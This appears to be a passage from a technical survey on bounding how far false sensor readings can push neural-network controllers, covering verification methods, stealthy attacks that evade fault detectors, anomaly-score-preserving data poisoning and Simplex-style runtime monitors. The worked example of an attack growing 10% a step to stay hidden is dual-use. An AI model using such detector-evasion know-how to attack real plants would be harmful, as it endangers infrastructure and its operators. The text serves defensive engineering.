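1. Assume that the readings stay within some range.
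2. Use a network verifier to find the largest command the policy could give for readings in that range.
3. Use the plant's equations to find the largest readings that such commands and the attack could produce together.
4. If those readings lie within the assumed range, the plant can never leave it. If not, widen the range and repeat.

For an unstable plant, they first split the policy into a linear part, which stabilises the plant, and a remainder, then apply the four steps to the remainder.

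The method was tested on a pole balanced on a moving cart. A small network, with 16 units per hidden layer, learned the task with PPO, and the attacker falsified the measured angle of the pole. In a linearised model of the plant, the method proved that angle errors of up to about 0.07 degrees cannot tilt the pole by more than 0.7 degrees. A method based on the Lipschitz constant gave the same guarantee only for errors up to 0.014 degrees.

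Wang and colleagues also designed an attack that pushes in time with the system's natural swing. With errors of 0.07 degrees, it tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees, a narrow range compared with most bounds on value loss. A million steps of random errors of the same size never tilted the pole beyond 0.073 degrees, so random testing would have underestimated the worst-case tilt by a factor of at least six.

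Later work handles nonlinear plants, but mostly without sensor attacks. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together, using layers with a built-in Lipschitz limit. Their condition allows for any disturbance of the state up to a known size. They applied the method to six systems, including a cart-pole, a robot arm and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.

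Vertovec and colleagues verified neural barrier functions for plants with two to four state variables, using networks with up to three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. Most proofs took less than three minutes, but one took 36 minutes and required checking about 3 million regions of the state space. An older verifier, dReal, needed 635 seconds for a proof that the new method finished in under 2 seconds. However, the number of regions can grow very quickly with each added state variable.

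Other proofs cover systems of similar size. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a verified controller for a levitating iron ball, a system with three state variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose design guarantees part of the Lyapunov condition, so there is less to verify. It leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

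The yearly neural network verification competition has included stability questions about a quadrotor. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes one version in which the controller receives the full state and another in which a second network estimates the state from measurements. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which a small network also stands in for the quadrotor's physics. A proof about that network applies to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the network and the real physics.

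### Realistic sets of attackers

Each of these proofs depends on which false readings it allows. Sensor ranges are the easiest limit to justify, but they are rarely enough. If the tank's controller rejects any reading outside 40 to 60 cm, it still accepts the 8 cm error that pushes the water out of its safe range.

Physical relationships between measurements place a stronger limit on false data. In a power network, for example, the readings at neighbouring buses and on the lines between them must agree. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) therefore assumes an attacker who can query the controller without knowing its weights, and who must keep the false data small enough to pass the operator's check for bad data. This assumption describes a real intruder better than one that allows an independent error at every bus.

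Attackers can also craft false readings to evade a fault detector. A typical detector predicts each reading from a model of the plant and raises an alarm when the reading differs too much from the prediction. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) defines a stealthy attack as one that leaves the alarm rate at its normal level. If the detector normally raises a false alarm in 1% of time steps, it still raises an alarm in 1% of them during a stealthy attack.

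Such a detector can fail completely on an unstable plant. Suppose it predicts that the next reading will be 1.1 times the last one plus the controller's correction. An attacker adds an error of 0.01 to the readings, small enough to pass as noise, and then increases it by 10% a step. Every later reading matches its prediction exactly, because a real deviation would grow in the same way. The controller steers the readings to zero while the true deviation keeps growing, and after 49 steps it is more than 1. On the stable plant, an error that matches the predictions has to shrink by 10% a step, so it soon becomes harmless. An operator of an unstable plant therefore cannot rely on this detector to enforce a perturbation budget, and needs an independent sensor.

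Checks on training data can also miss an attack. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) studies controllers designed from recorded data that engineers screen with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of readings is given their normal correlations. The paper's attack transforms the data without changing this score, even for data the attacker has not yet seen, and can still make the resulting controller destabilise the plant.

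### Does a backup controller make bounds unnecessary?

Many engineers would avoid analysing the network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor detects imminent danger and switches from the unverified controller to a simple backup. In one aircraft system of this type, the backup rolls the plane and pulls it up to keep it from hitting the ground.

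The safety proof relies on recoverable states, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines as those from which the backup can keep the plant safe from then on. Before each step, the monitor checks whether the plant would still be recoverable if the network acted once more. If not, the backup takes over. The plant then stays safe whatever the network does, even if the network contains a backdoor or learned from poisoned data. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their simulations, neural networks flying groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but no aircraft collided.

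If the sensors are accurate, the objection is right, and safety does not require a bound on the network. But the proof assumes that the monitor and the backup work correctly, and false readings can cause both to fail. On the tank, a monitor and a backup that use the same gauge as the network would fail along with the network, as would an alarm that uses that gauge.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves when a monitor can keep the plant safe despite corrupted sensors, without interrupting the network while the plant is well inside its limits. For noise-free measurements and an attacker who controls q sensors, this is possible exactly when the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. For example, if one of three gauges on a tank is corrupted, the other two agree and give the correct level, but if there are only two gauges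 and they disagree, nobody can tell which is right. With noisy measurements, the condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

The theorem assumes the attacker can also influence the network's commands and so push the plant into the states that the false readings hide. Al-Eryani tested such an attacker on a simulated mobile phone network with six cells and eight measurements. The condition held for one corrupted measurement, but the attacker controlled two. A deviation above 1 meant a cell was overloaded.

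| Monitor's rule | Largest deviation | Backup took over |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one state that fits the readings, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Use the least-squares estimate | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Switch when the readings leave the state ambiguous | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Switch when any state that fits the readings is near the limit | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The same, but ignoring the monitor's own delay | 18.5 | Step 18 |

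The fourth rule keeps the plant safe even when the condition fails, because the true state is always among those that fit noise-free readings. However, an attacker who can bring the plant near the limit can force a switch at will. At a plant like ENEOS's, that might mean more steam and more work for the operators, but not an accident. A bound on the network is useful because such switches are harder to force when false readings cannot push the network far from the target.

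The last row shows why delay matters. The monitor needed several measurements to work out the state, so its estimate was already out of date. Suppose the plant is x′ = 1.1x + u, the network can push it by up to 0.05 a step, and the backup can recover from any deviation up to 1. If the switch takes five steps, the monitor has to act by the time the deviation reaches 0.43. If it takes twelve, no threshold is low enough, because the network could push the plant from its target to a deviation beyond 1 in that time.

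More sensors do not always help. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that identical copies of a component can share the same faults, and recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. Position matters too. In Al-Eryani's simulation, the monitor could tolerate two corrupted measurements when two trusted counters were in neighbouring cells, but only one when they were far apart. With three trusted counters, it could determine the state from those alone, even if all six other measurements were false. Stating the safety limit for the total load instead of for every cell also raised the number of corrupted measurements it could tolerate from one to three.

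Designers can also include uncertainty about the plant's state in the safety filter. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions for a safe set that holds under every possible sensor attack on a linear system, if enough sensors remain uncompromised. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a filter for controllers that use neural networks to interpret their sensors. The filter uses reachability analysis and allows for a range of possible true states. A wider range makes it intervene earlier, so for both the backup and the network, how much protection limits normal operation depends on how accurately the uncompromised sensors can determine the state.
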